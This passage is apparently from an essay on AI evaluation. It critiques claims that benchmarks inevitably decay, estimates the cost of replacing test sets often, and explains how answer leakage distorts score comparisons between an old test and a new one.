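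They also overstate how quickly standards decay. They describe models as adapting during an evaluation, but an ordinary test doesn't change a model. Models adapt when developers train on the results or use them to choose between versions. And although they call decay inevitable, the rankings from two image recognition tests remained almost intact after a decade of heavy use. They argue more convincingly for checking tests regularly than for assuming that every test will decay, and regular checks could also keep a good test from being thrown away.

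Replacing a test regularly takes a lot of work. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set. If each item took an expert an hour to write and check, replacing such a test every three months would take 40,000 hours a year, or about 20 people working full time. A new test also has no track record, so at first nobody knows how well it predicts performance in real use. And a company that has to stay under a legal limit can't plan properly if the measure keeps changing.

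Frequent replacement also makes progress harder to follow. Suppose the best model scores 80% on the old test this year, and next year's best model scores 76% on a new one. The lower score could be due to a worse model or a harder test. The evaluator can find out by giving this year's model the new test too. If this year's model scores 70%, next year's model is six points better on the same test.

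But this comparison becomes unreliable if the evaluator waits until the old test has failed. If leaked answers account for ten of the 80 points a model scored on the old test this year, the two tests are equally hard, and the ten-point drop measures contamination instead of difficulty. Anyone who used that drop to convert other models' old scores would also take ten points off scores that the leak hadn't inflated. A sunset clause helps because it makes evaluators introduce the new test while the old one still works.
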